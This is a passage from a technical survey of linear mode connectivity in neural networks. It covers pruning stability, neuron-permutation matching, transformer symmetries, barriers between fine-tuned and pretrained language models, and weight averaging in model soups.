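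For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-10 on ten classes of ImageNet, copies of the subnetworks pruned on distilled data were linearly connected from step 0, while copies of the full networks and of subnetworks from ordinary pruning were not. An unstable network can therefore contain a stable subnetwork at its random starting weights. However, the stable subnetworks trained to a higher loss. McDermott and Parhi suggest that pruning on distilled data removes weights that fit unusual images, which would make the loss landscape flatter and the data harder to fit well.

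They then combined the methods, applying eight rounds of pruning on distilled data, which left about 17% of the weights, followed by ordinary pruning with rewinding to step 0. Ordinary pruning alone could not find a matching subnetwork with more than 90% of the weights deleted. The combination could, and at high sparsities its subnetworks were about as accurate as those rewound to epoch 3.

This is the best evidence here that stability helps pruning succeed, since the improvement came without any later rewinding. But the distilled images change both which weights survive and how stable the network is, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of stability. Separating the two would require masks of equal quality that differ only in stability.

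### Finding tickets without repeated training

Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network repeatedly, and Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) note in *One Loop, Two Gains* that the computation required has largely confined it to research. They added it to active learning, which already retrains a network from scratch each time people label more images. The sparse networks matched the full ones with up to 95% of the weights deleted. Because the training set keeps growing, the method lets some deleted weights return before each round.

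In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) avoid the repeated runs. They train the full network for a few epochs and freeze its weights. They give each weight a probability of surviving and adjust all the probabilities together by gradient descent to keep the sparse network's outputs close to the full network's. The mask keeps the weights with the highest probabilities, and training continues from the frozen values.

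With 99.3% of ResNet-20's weights deleted, leaving about 1,900, Arora and Teuscher's method reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 7.9 minutes, including the time to train the sparse network. Iterative pruning with rewinding reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. Neither subnetwork matched the full network, which reached 92.1%. At 98.2% sparsity, rewinding was still more accurate, with 83.5% against 81.7%. It was also more accurate on ResNet-50 with 90% of the weights deleted, with 71.3% against 66.3%, although Arora and Teuscher had weakened it by deleting 54% of the weights per round to save time. They acknowledge that their method can't equal rewinding at sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy.

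The result shows that finding a useful mask at extreme sparsity doesn't require information from the end of training. It is weaker evidence about stability, because the search starts several epochs into training, at a point chosen with the stable phase in mind. On ResNet-20, Arora and Teuscher also found that the masks from rewinding preserved the full network's outputs poorly just after pruning, even at sparsities where those masks gave the best accuracy after training. A subnetwork therefore doesn't need to resemble the full network at the rewinding step to train well.

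### What a ticket preserves in a toy model

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied what survives pruning in networks small enough to inspect. Each network receives a list of true-or-false inputs and must decide whether any of several groups of four inputs is entirely true. A neuron can detect a group by giving its four inputs positive weights. A layer before the neurons mixes the inputs, so this pattern appears only when the two layers' weights are multiplied together.

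They compared networks with 256 weights in the layer they pruned. A full layer of 16 neurons reached 70.7% accuracy, and a layer of 32 neurons with half its weights deleted at random reached 73.6%. When they instead trained the full 32-neuron layer, chose which weights to keep, and rewound those to step 0, accuracy rose to 76.7%, close to the 77.1% of the unpruned 32-neuron layer. For this comparison, they ranked weights by the estimated effect of deleting them, not just by size.

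Before training, 37% of patterns were nearly correct under both the random mask and the ticket. But of the places that held a correct pattern after training, 69% were nearly correct at the start in the ticket, compared with 55% under the random mask. Rewinding to epoch 10 raised the ticket's figure to 79%. A good mask thus puts the starting weights close to a working solution, similar to what Evci and colleagues found when they measured distance.

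Bebchuk and Shavit stress that their account applies to small networks computing logical formulas and may not carry over to larger ones. In these small networks, retraining often rebuilt a pattern on a different neuron from the one that had held it in the full network. A ticket therefore preserves a set of patterns but not their assignment to particular neurons. Two networks that hold the same patterns on different neurons could have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function.

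## Interpolation after matching up the neurons

Two trained networks can store the same patterns in different neurons, as in Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks. Averaging their weights then mixes neurons that represent different patterns. To avoid this, researchers reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before interpolating. Reordering doesn't change a network's outputs, so a barrier that disappears afterwards came only from the order of the neurons.

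### The order of the neurons

A hidden layer takes the outputs x of the previous layer and computes

σ(Wx + b),

where σ is the activation function. Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and b holds one bias per neuron. The neuron's outgoing weights form a column of the next layer's matrix. Swapping two rows of W, the same two entries of b and the same two columns of the next matrix leaves the next layer with the same sum, added up in a different order. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, write a reordering of all the layers as

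Wᵢ′ = Pᵢ Wᵢ Pᵢ₋₁ᵀ and bᵢ′ = Pᵢ bᵢ.

Pᵢ is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits, and the network computes the same function in every order.

The smallest example has two neurons. Because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero,

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The two neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1, and both have outgoing weight 1. Swapping them gives incoming weights −1 and 1, and the network still computes |x|. Averaging the two versions gives incoming weights 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. A mixture with proportion α of the first version outputs |2α − 1| · |x|, which is half the right answer at α = 0.75. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, the mean squared error rises from 0 at both ends to 1 in the middle, so there is a barrier of 1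 between two networks that compute the same function.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that the usual random starting weights are equally likely for any order of the neurons, and that training from a reordered start gives the same result, reordered. Two networks trained from different starting weights will therefore almost never have corresponding neurons in the same positions, even if they learn the same features.

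### The conjecture that one basin holds most solutions

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, measured barriers between networks trained from different random starts. On MNIST, the barrier in training error was 1.7 percentage points for a network with one wide hidden layer. It was about 90 points for VGG-16 and 89 for ResNet-18, although both mislabelled fewer than 1% of the test digits. In shallow networks, the barrier grew as they widened the layers, peaked near the width at which the network could just fit its training data, and then shrank.

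"The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks" conjectures that most loss barriers between separately trained networks come from neuron order. Under this conjecture, if the networks are wide enough, most solutions that SGD finds belong to a set in which the neurons of each network can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The many separate basins would then be reordered versions of a single one. The paper leaves out the rescaling of neighbouring layers, the other well-known symmetry of ReLU networks, because SGD tends to reach solutions whose layers are already balanced.

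There are too many possible neuron orders to check them all, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly. They randomly reordered the neurons of one trained network many times, then compared the barriers between the resulting versions with the barriers between separately trained networks. The two kinds of barrier were similar in size across more than 3,000 trained networks of different designs, widths and depths. The conjecture predicts this, but the result is weak evidence for the conjecture in deep networks. Their barriers are close to the ceiling set by random guessing, and two networks that had learned quite different functions would also have a barrier near that ceiling. Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture for very wide networks with one hidden layer, but only at their random starting weights, before training.

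### Weight matching

In 2022, Ainsworth and co-workers published Git Re-Basin, a set of practical algorithms for finding a good order for the neurons. The best known is weight matching, which looks for the reordering of network B's neurons that brings its weights closest to those of network A. The idea is that two neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably compute similar functions. In the |x| example, the squared distance between the incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is 4 + 4 = 8, and swapping the neurons of one network reduces it to 0.

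Finding the best order of neurons for a single layer is an assignment problem that can be solved exactly. But reordering one layer also reorders the columns of the next layer's weight matrix, and finding the best order for all layers together is computationally intractable. Weight matching therefore solves one layer at a time with the others held fixed, and repeats this until no layer can be improved, though the result may not be the best order. Git Re-Basin also includes activation matching, which pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same examples, and a method that adjusts the order directly to lower the loss of the interpolated networks.

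Weight matching removed the barrier only between very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width and VGG-16 had to be 4 times its usual width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wide ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the standard one. The networks also had to use layer normalization.

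Jordan and co-workers extended the method to networks with batch normalization, and to networks with no normalization, in *REPAIR*. They corrected a loss of variation inside the mixtures. Each neuron in the middle mixture receives roughly the average of what two matched neurons received, and those neurons are similar but not identical. If both signals have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is

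v(1 + ρ)/2.

When two matched neurons have a correlation of 0.6, averaging them removes a fifth of the variance in their activity. This reduction can build up from layer to layer until the later layers hardly respond to the input. Rescaling each neuron in the interpolated network, so that the mean and spread of its activity match those of the two original neurons, corrects the problem. Without this correction, measured barriers can be too high even when the neurons correspond well.

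### Why width matters

Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, explain the effect of width in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. A "teacher" network with one hidden layer of M neurons produces the targets, and a "student" with m neurons learns to copy it. The teacher's neurons have weights at right angles to one another, and the student's outgoing weights are fixed at 1. At zero loss, every student neuron must either be switched off or point in the same direction as a teacher neuron, and the lengths of the student neurons that share a direction must add up to 1.

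If the student has as many neurons as the teacher, each teacher neuron has exactly one counterpart. Any two perfect students are then reorderings of each other, and matching removes the barrier completely. A slightly larger student can divide the work in different ways. Suppose the teacher computes relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), and two students have three neurons each:

- Student A: ½x₁, ½x₁ and x₂
- Student B: x₁, ½x₂ and ½x₂

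Each expression is the input to one ReLU, and both students reproduce the teacher exactly. In the order shown, the middle neurons of the two students respond to different inputs, and no reordering matches all three pairs. Averaging the students gives neurons with inputs ¾x₁, ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ and ¾x₂. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the averaged network outputs 0.75, while the teacher outputs 1.

Zhan and colleagues calculated that the barrier left after the best matching peaks when the student has twice as many neurons as the teacher. In much wider students, many neurons do the same job, so the leftover mismatches matter less and the barrier shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the width. Quadrupling the width then halves the barrier. The earlier bound by Entezari and colleagues shrinks as m^(−1/(2d+4)) for d inputs, so for MNIST's 784-pixel images, doubling the width would lower it by less than 0.05%.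 The calculation by Zhan and colleagues assumes that training spreads the spare neurons over the teacher's directions at random, which they checked in simulations. Their experiments on MNIST and on more complex networks showed a similar trend.

Very wide networks may not need matching. Ito and colleagues averaged separately trained networks without reordering them and found that the accuracy of the averaged network improved steadily with width. For a VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the midpoint was 1.3 points less accurate than the original networks, compared with 7.0 points after weight matching. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, accuracy fell by 2.7 points without matching and 5.1 points with it. Each figure is the mean of only three merges, whose results varied a lot. Both ResNet-20 drops exceed the 2-point cutoff of Frankle and colleagues.

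Their explanation follows from multiplying out two layers. Let W_A and W_B be the second-layer weights of the two networks, and z_A and z_B the signals that reach them. If ReLU acts almost linearly on the mixture, the second layer at the midpoint computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B) + ¼(W_A z_B + W_B z_A).

In wide networks trained with weight decay, each weight matrix responds to only a few directions, and the directions used by one network are nearly at right angles to those used by the other, so the last bracket is close to zero. The midpoint behaves like the two networks running side by side with a weaker signal, and its prediction is like an average of theirs. Its outputs are too small, which raises the loss without changing the predicted labels. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the outputs by a constant, fitted on a fifth of the test set, before measuring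 the loss barrier. The barrier then approached zero as width increased. With weaker weight decay, the networks were no longer connected by a straight line of low loss.

A flat line between two very wide networks is therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than it first seemed, because the line may be nearly flat whatever the order of the neurons.

### Accuracy gains near the endpoints

Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and matched them in pairs. Mixtures close to one of the two matched networks were slightly more accurate than that network. This gain shrank in narrower networks, from 0.18 points at 16 times the usual width to 0.12 at 8 times and 0.05 at 4 times. Without matching, the same mixtures were on average slightly worse than the nearer network.

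A small random change to the weights might have improved accuracy by itself, so Kiss and colleagues moved each network the same distance in a random direction, and the gain disappeared. They then reflected about half of the partner's weights around the first network's, so that a weight of 0.7 became 0.3 if the first network's was 0.5. The reflected partner is as far away in every weight as the original, but moving towards it didn't help either. The gain depends on moving towards another trained network with corresponding neurons.

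The gains were larger earlier in training. They were also larger after Kiss and colleagues deleted 95% of the weights without retraining, which lowered accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%. Mixing in some of the partner network then recovered about 1.5 points. At the usual width and at twice that width, the gains were negligible and the barriers remained large even after matching.

### Transformers

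Reordering neurons is only one of the changes that leave a transformer's function intact. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists several others. Each attention head multiplies pairs of weight matrices together, so multiplying one matrix in a pair by an invertible matrix changes nothing if the other is multiplied by the inverse. Reordering the heads also leaves the function intact, because the layer adds up their outputs.

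The residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, allows more changes than reordering. If the normalization depends only on the stream's length as a vector, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights leaves the function unchanged. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and one network stores a feature in the first number while another stores it equally in both. A 45-degree rotation can match the two networks, while reordering the numbers cannot.

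Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers and small language models of the GPT-2 type from different random starts. They then matched them in several ways and measured the barrier in test loss:

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
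| Learned matching, residual stream reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching adjusts the rotation and the orders by gradient descent to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. It chooses only among versions of the second network that compute the same function, so it searches for a low-loss line between the two networks without changing what either has learned. The models had six layers, and the language models kept a clear barrier even under the best method.

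*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) examines how a transformer's method of tracking word order affects these symmetries. Many current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates one of the two vectors a head compares by an angle that depends on how far apart the words are. The rotation sits between two weight matrices, so an inserted matrix cancels only if applying it before or after the rotation gives the same result. This leaves far fewer equivalent versions of the network.

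Tran and colleagues developed a matching method for both kinds of attention and tested it by giving parts of trained models new random weights and retraining only those parts. When they replaced just the first attention layer, the resulting models were linearly connected after matching, but this test is fairly easy because all the other weights were identical. When they replaced the whole model, they found connected pairs only on small data sets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, the barrier remained even after they searched over many head orders and random starts. They don't claim that no low-barrier line exists there, since no one has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer or a way to prove that a given match is the best one.

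### One reordering for a pair or for all

Sharma and colleagues noticed that researchers used the conjecture to mean different things. In the weak version, any two networks can be matched, but each pair may need its own reordering of neurons. In the strong version, each network has one fixed reordering that connects it to all the others. If network C needs one order to connect with A and a different one to connect with B, the weak version can still hold, but nobody could average all three networks at once. Only the strong version would make the loss landscape behave like a single convex basin.

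Earlier experiments matched networks in pairs, so they supported only the weak version, and mainly for wide networks. To test the strong version, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. It fell as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than when they matched A to B directly. They consider the strong version possible for very wide networks, although no experiment so far has shown the barrier vanishing.

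Sharma and colleagues also found evidence for an intermediate claim, that a single reordering of the neurons can connect two whole sequences of networks. For two VGG-16 networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, they computed a reordering at the end of training and applied it to every earlier stage. The error barrier between the finished networks was about 70 points without matching, and with this reordering it was 3 to 8 points throughout training. They call such networks "essentially" connected, although even 3 points exceeds the cutoff of Frankle and colleagues.

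Sharma and colleagues copied each of the two networks partway through training and trained the copies with different data orders. When they made the copies after about five epochs, by which point copies of the same network were stable, the reordering computed from the two original networks also connected a copy of one to a copy of the other. This supports the idea that stable copies are in the same basin as their original.

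Reordering the neurons also makes it possible to reuse a pruning mask on another network. Sharma and colleagues pruned one network iteratively, used the reordering to transfer its mask to the other network, then rewound that network's weights and trained it. The masked network matched the full network's accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights left. Without the reordering, the transferred mask failed at every sparsity. The mask therefore contains information that is useful in other runs, but only if the neurons are matched.

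### Networks that keep neurons in fixed roles

A different approach is to build the network so that its neurons can't exchange roles. Bürgin and colleagues study designs that replace a layer's weights W with

F + D ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. F and D are fixed and the same in every run, and only W is trained. A pruning mask is a special case, with F equal to zero and D made up of ones and zeros.

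Making the neurons different doesn't always determine which neuron learns which function, because one neuron may be able to compute the same function as another from different inputs. Suppose the second input is always a tenth of the first. A neuron with no connection to the first input can still recover it from the second, but it needs a weight ten times as large. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training will tend to use a neuron connected to the first input. If the two inputs were always equal, either neuron could compute the function with the same size of weight, and separate runs might use different neurons. Bürgin and colleagues use this weight penalty to explain why some asymmetric designs allow separately trained networks to be averaged without first matching their neurons and others don't.

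### Matching copies with the same starting weights

In an ordinary layer, the random starting weights largely determine which neuron takes which role. Copies in instability analysis share those weights, so their neurons match exactly at first, but SGD noise could still break the match. Suppose the |x| network starts with incoming weights of 0.01 and −0.01. Changing each weight in one copy by just 0.02 in the right direction reverses their signs, and training could then lead one copy to (1, −1) and the other to (−1, 1). Both copies would have learned the same function, and the barrier between them would come only from the swapped neurons.

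Kwok and colleagues tried both weight matching and activation matching on their slightly altered copies, and neither lowered the barriers. They concluded that instability probably leads the copies to learn different functions rather than just reordering their neurons.

The inference is uncertain because a matching algorithm gives only an upper limit on the lowest barrier that reordering could achieve. If the barrier falls, neuron order was at least partly responsible, but if it doesn't, either the networks differ in more than neuron order or the algorithm missed a good order. Kwok and colleagues argue that a miss is unlikely, since weight matching lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks with different starting weights, even where other methods do better. But it didn't lower the barrier at all between copies with the same starting weights.

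Other results suggest that weight matching is a poor detector here. The ResNet-20 in the main experiments was roughly twice the standard width, judging by its number of weights, and Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained after matching at that width. Sharma and colleagues showed that weight matching can fail even when a good order of the neurons exists. It failed on networks early in training and on heavily pruned ones, although the order computed from the finished, unpruned networks worked. They also found that stability to SGD noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching to succeed.

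Even a perfect matching algorithm could not remove the barrier between the two students in the example based on Zhan and colleagues' analysis, although they compute the same function. A barrier that remains after the best reordering can therefore mean that two networks divide the same computation differently among their neurons.

Kwok and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on matching. They compared the outputs of the last hidden block in each pair of copies, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the neurons. Copies altered earlier or by larger amounts were less similar, and less similar copies tended to have higher barriers between them. Swapped neurons alone could not produce this pattern. But some pairs with no barrier also differed on this measure, so a difference in the hidden outputs doesn't by itself imply a barrier.

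## Fine-tuned and language models

Matching up neurons is one way to keep the loss flat along the line between two trained networks. The other, as Yao and colleagues point out, is to give both networks the same early training, which fine-tuning does. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, taken from a model already trained on a large general data set, so two runs are copies forked at the end of pretraining. The image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues became stable well before the end of training, so fine-tuned copies should be stable too.

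Two differences make this less certain. The copies in instability analysis continue training on the same task, while fine-tuned copies switch to a new one, often with a new learning rate and optimizer. Weights that are well inside a basin of the old loss may be close to a ridge of the new one. Fine-tuning a classifier also usually means adding an output layer with random weights, so if each run draws its own layer, the copies already differ at the fork.

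### Fine-tuned image models

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on 50,000 images from each of four collections: chest X-rays, photographs, clip art, and quick sketches from an online drawing game. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned on the same collection, and some mixtures of the two were slightly better than either network.

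Networks trained from scratch on the same images had clear barriers between them. Starting both runs from the same random weights lowered the barriers only slightly, which agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 was unstable when runs were forked at step 0.

Fine-tuned networks also ended closer together than networks trained from scratch. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the distance was 200 for fine-tuned networks and 255 for those trained from scratch, but only the latter had a barrier between them, so distance alone doesn't explain the result.

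Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated between networks fine-tuned on different image collections, such as photographs and clip art, that share 345 classes. When they tested the interpolated networks on one of the collections, accuracy rose in the middle of the line. They concluded that all these networks were in the same basin.

Fine-tuning on very few images can also leave copies connected. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on one image per class from datasets of satellite photographs, pet breeds and textures. Each run used a different random choice of images. For every pair of SGD-trained networks they tried, the barrier was zero on both the full training set and the test set.

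The networks had moved in quite different directions from the pretrained weights. The distance between two of them was 1.05 to 1.20 times their average distance from those weights, so their directions differed by about 63 to 74 degrees if both moved equally far. However, each run had only 30 training steps (30 passes over images that all fitted into one mini-batch), which makes the flat lines less surprising.

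The result also applies only to SGD. With Adam, the first step was 82 to 213 times larger relative to the weights than with SGD, and the fine-tuned model often did worse than the original. When Adam's learning rate was reduced so that its first step matched SGD's, average accuracy across six data sets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, about the same as with SGD. Mrabah and colleagues attribute the failure to Adam's estimate of typical gradient size, which is too small when it is based on a handful of images.

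### Several basins for one language model

Fine-tuned language models can end in different basins. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared many runs of the language model BERT, all from the same pretrained weights, on three tasks:

- MNLI: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (100 runs)
- QQP: deciding whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing (100 runs)
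- CoLA: deciding whether a sentence is grammatical (48 runs)

They measured what they call the convexity gap, the largest barrier between any two points on the line between two runs. Because the points need not be the ends of the line, the gap also detects a rise in loss that follows a dip.

Juneja and colleagues then sorted the runs into two groups by their convexity gaps on ordinary validation data. Runs in the same group were well connected, and runs in different groups had barriers between them. To find out how the groups differed, the researchers used diagnostic test sets, which contain examples on which common shortcuts fail. For example, a model that relies on shared words will conclude that "the cat scared the dog" follows from "the dog scared the cat". HANS, the diagnostic set for MNLI, contains many such pairs. PAWS-QQP, the set for QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged,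 and the set for CoLA contains sentences from linguistics papers that the training data did not cover.

| Task and score | Ordinary test, larger group | Ordinary test, smaller group | Diagnostic test, larger group | Diagnostic test, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with the right answers | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

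On MNLI, the groups differed by half a point on the ordinary test and by 20 points on the diagnostic one. The smaller group, 12 of the 100 runs, behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. The larger group did better but still made the same mistake 70% of the time. It also tended to accept any grammatical unit of the first sentence as a valid conclusion, such as "the dog barked" from "if the dog barked, the cat ran". The smaller group made this error less often, so the two groups had learned different shortcuts.

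The link is weaker on the other two tasks. On QQP, the groups differed only slightly on the diagnostic test, PAWS-QQP, and the score on ordinary questions predicted the convexity gaps better than the diagnostic score did. Juneja and colleagues therefore suggest that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the groups. On CoLA, the smaller group was a single run, which had the best diagnostic score of all 48 runs.

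Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps at three points during fine-tuning on QQP and found that the groups did not merge with more training. Some runs near the boundary between the groups drifted into the larger one, but runs well inside either group became more separated from the other group. A researcher might therefore be able to predict early in fine-tuning which shortcut a model will learn.

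To test whether the groups differed only in neuron order, Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Git Re-Basin to the neurons within each attention head. The best order the algorithm found was the existing one. Kwok and colleagues got the same result with fine-tuned BERT models and vision transformers. Each neuron still resembled its own counterpart more than any other neuron, so neurons are unlikely to have swapped roles. However, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may have missed a better order.

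The MNLI and QQP runs do not isolate the effect of SGD noise, because each run also drew its own random output layer. The 48 CoLA runs started from the same output layer and differed only in data order, and just one had substantial barriers to the others. With only one outlier, Juneja and colleagues say that the difference between the tasks could be due to chance.

The output layer does seem to matter. When Juneja and colleagues trained it alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the gaps on MNLI shrank and the runs no longer divided clearly into groups. Training the output layer alone is a convex problem, so every run begins the second stage with nearly the same weights.

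### Longer pretraining can lower stability

If fine-tuning is a fork from a late step, longer pretraining should make the copies more stable. Kwok and colleagues found this for small image models. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10 with identical noise, slightly altering the weights of one. Copies forked after 0.24% of pretraining had barriers much like those of ordinary training. Copies forked late in pretraining had no measurable barrier for alterations of up to 1%. The weights of these late copies still ended about 40 apart, whether the alteration was 0.001% or 1%, so the copies had drifted apart without leaving the basin.

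Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a version of BERT with checkpoints released from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, QNLI and RTE, which both involve judging whether one piece of text supports another, the fully pretrained checkpoint had the largest barriers.

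Longer pretraining could also make fine-tuning less stable for OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, starting from checkpoints saved after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining.

Results from vision transformers hint at something similar. Two of the models Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned had the same size and original pretraining, but one had also been trained on the standard ImageNet classes. That model's barriers were about ten times as large as the other's. This comparison is less direct because they had no checkpoints from within a single pretraining run.

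They speculate that this happens because long pretraining overfits the model to its pretraining data, so that small changes during fine-tuning do more damage. They support this by noting that the final MultiBERT checkpoint was the least accurate on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining steps | QNLI before fine-tuning | QNLI after | RTE before fine-tuning | RTE after |
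|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 54 | 84 | 53 | 64 |
| 200,000 | 52 | 89 | 53 | 64 |
| 2,000,000 | 44 | 91 | 47 | 66 |

This is weak support. Both tasks have two possible answers, so the accuracies before fine-tuning are all close to chance, as expected of models that have not yet trained on the task. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks, so any overfitting did not stop it from learning them. The barriers are averages over only two runs.

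Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, on MNLI. They found no clear groups among the runs, and RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS. But the barriers between RoBERTa runs were about as large as those between BERT runs. Longer pretraining may therefore change which solutions fine-tuning can reach without lowering the barriers between them, though RoBERTa's pretraining also differed from BERT's in its objective and settings.

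### Barriers between pretraining runs

Researchers have to train the same language model from scratch several times to find when it becomes stable during pretraining, because fine-tuning experiments don't show this. Speck and Shepard (2026) did so with the 124-million-weight GPT-2 in *Learned, Then Lost*, although they were studying the effect of a single training example. They trained 32 models for 9,536 steps each on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text.

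In 24 of the runs, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the mini-batch at step 200 with a passage about a real person, a passage about an invented one, or random characters. The other eight runs had no replacement, and each used a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the data order. Each of the 24 runs used the same seed as one of these eight, and the two were identical to the last bit until step 200.

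| Pair of models | Average barrier in loss | Average distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Altered run and its twin (24 pairs) | 0.148 | 235 |
| Twins with different seeds (28 pairs) | 4.93 | 533 |

Changing one row moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the seed did, but the barrier was only 3% as high (0.148 compared with 4.93). The trained models had a loss of about 3.2. With one row changed, the worst mixture gave the correct next token about 14% less probability, on a geometric average, than the trained models did. With a different seed, the worst mixture gave it less than 1% of the probability that the trained models did.

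Speck and Shepard conclude that the altered row moved the model within its basin but not out of it. The barrier was small, but it was above 0.11 in all 24 pairs, so a strict cutoff would count them as unconnected. The barrier between different seeds is also too high to be a fair comparison, because part of it probably comes from neurons being in different positions.

The kind of text made little difference to the average barrier, which was 0.146 for the passage about a real person, 0.153 for the invented person and 0.145 for random characters. The models learned the passages and still predicted them measurably better 50 steps later, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this effect by the end of training. Meanwhile, the distance between each pair of models kept growing, from 0.4% of the distance between different seeds at step 249 to 41% at step 5,049.

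The two runs differed by a single disturbance, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, so ordinary SGD noise would probably produce a larger barrier. The comparison between seeds doesn't isolate the effect of this noise, because those models also had different starting weights. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-2 is stable to changes in data order from step 200, 2% of the way through its training.

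### How little researchers have measured in large models

Testing pretraining runs takes a lot of computing time. One of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours, so the whole set took more than 300 hours for a model that is very small by current standards. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* measured barriers between GPT-2 models of about 30 million and 50 million weights, with five random seeds.

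Larger models, such as OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, appear mostly in fine-tuning experiments. Kwok and colleagues call the training dynamics of billion-weight language models "severely understudied". None of these studies measures when in pretraining a billion-weight model becomes stable to data order, and today's largest models have hundreds of times as many weights.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated directly between independently pretrained language models and found large barriers. They then adjusted both models, without changing either model's outputs, to lower the loss on the line between them. Earlier methods had adjusted only one model. With both models adjusted, the barrier on Wikipedia text was close to zero for models with 160 million weights and small but still present for models with billions.

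This suggests that much of the barrier between separately pretrained models comes from how they arrange their computations. The result doesn't show how sensitive pretraining is to data order, because the models had different starting points.

### Averaging the weights of several models

If the line between two models is low, an engineer can replace both with a single model partway along it. The usual way to combine several models is to run all of them and average their predictions, which multiplies the cost of every answer. Averaging their weights instead produces one model, which costs no more to run than any of the originals:

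W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

The average of two models' weights is the midpoint of the interpolation line between them, so the interpolation test directly measures whether averaging them will work. Neyshabur and colleagues found that some mixtures perform better than both endpoints, which is an example of what averaging can gain.

In 2022 Wortsman and co-workers gave the name "model soups" to averages of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. According to Juneja and colleagues, soups work well for image classification but less well for text. Their results may explain this, because the average of two models from different basins can land on the barrier between them. Of 100 MNLI runs, 12 were in the smaller group, so a soup of five randomly chosen runs would include at least one of them 48% of the time.

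Testing every pair of models isn't always enough when a soup averages more than two. The average of three models is in the middle of the triangle they form, but pairwise interpolation tests only the edges. Juneja and colleagues found a region of higher loss inside such triangles even when all three models came from the same group, though the increase was smaller than when the groups were mixed. Measuring the loss of the average itself is safer.

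Soups are one type of model merging. Crisostomi distinguishes merging models trained separately on the same task, which requires matching their neurons first, from merging models fine-tuned from one base model on the same or different tasks.

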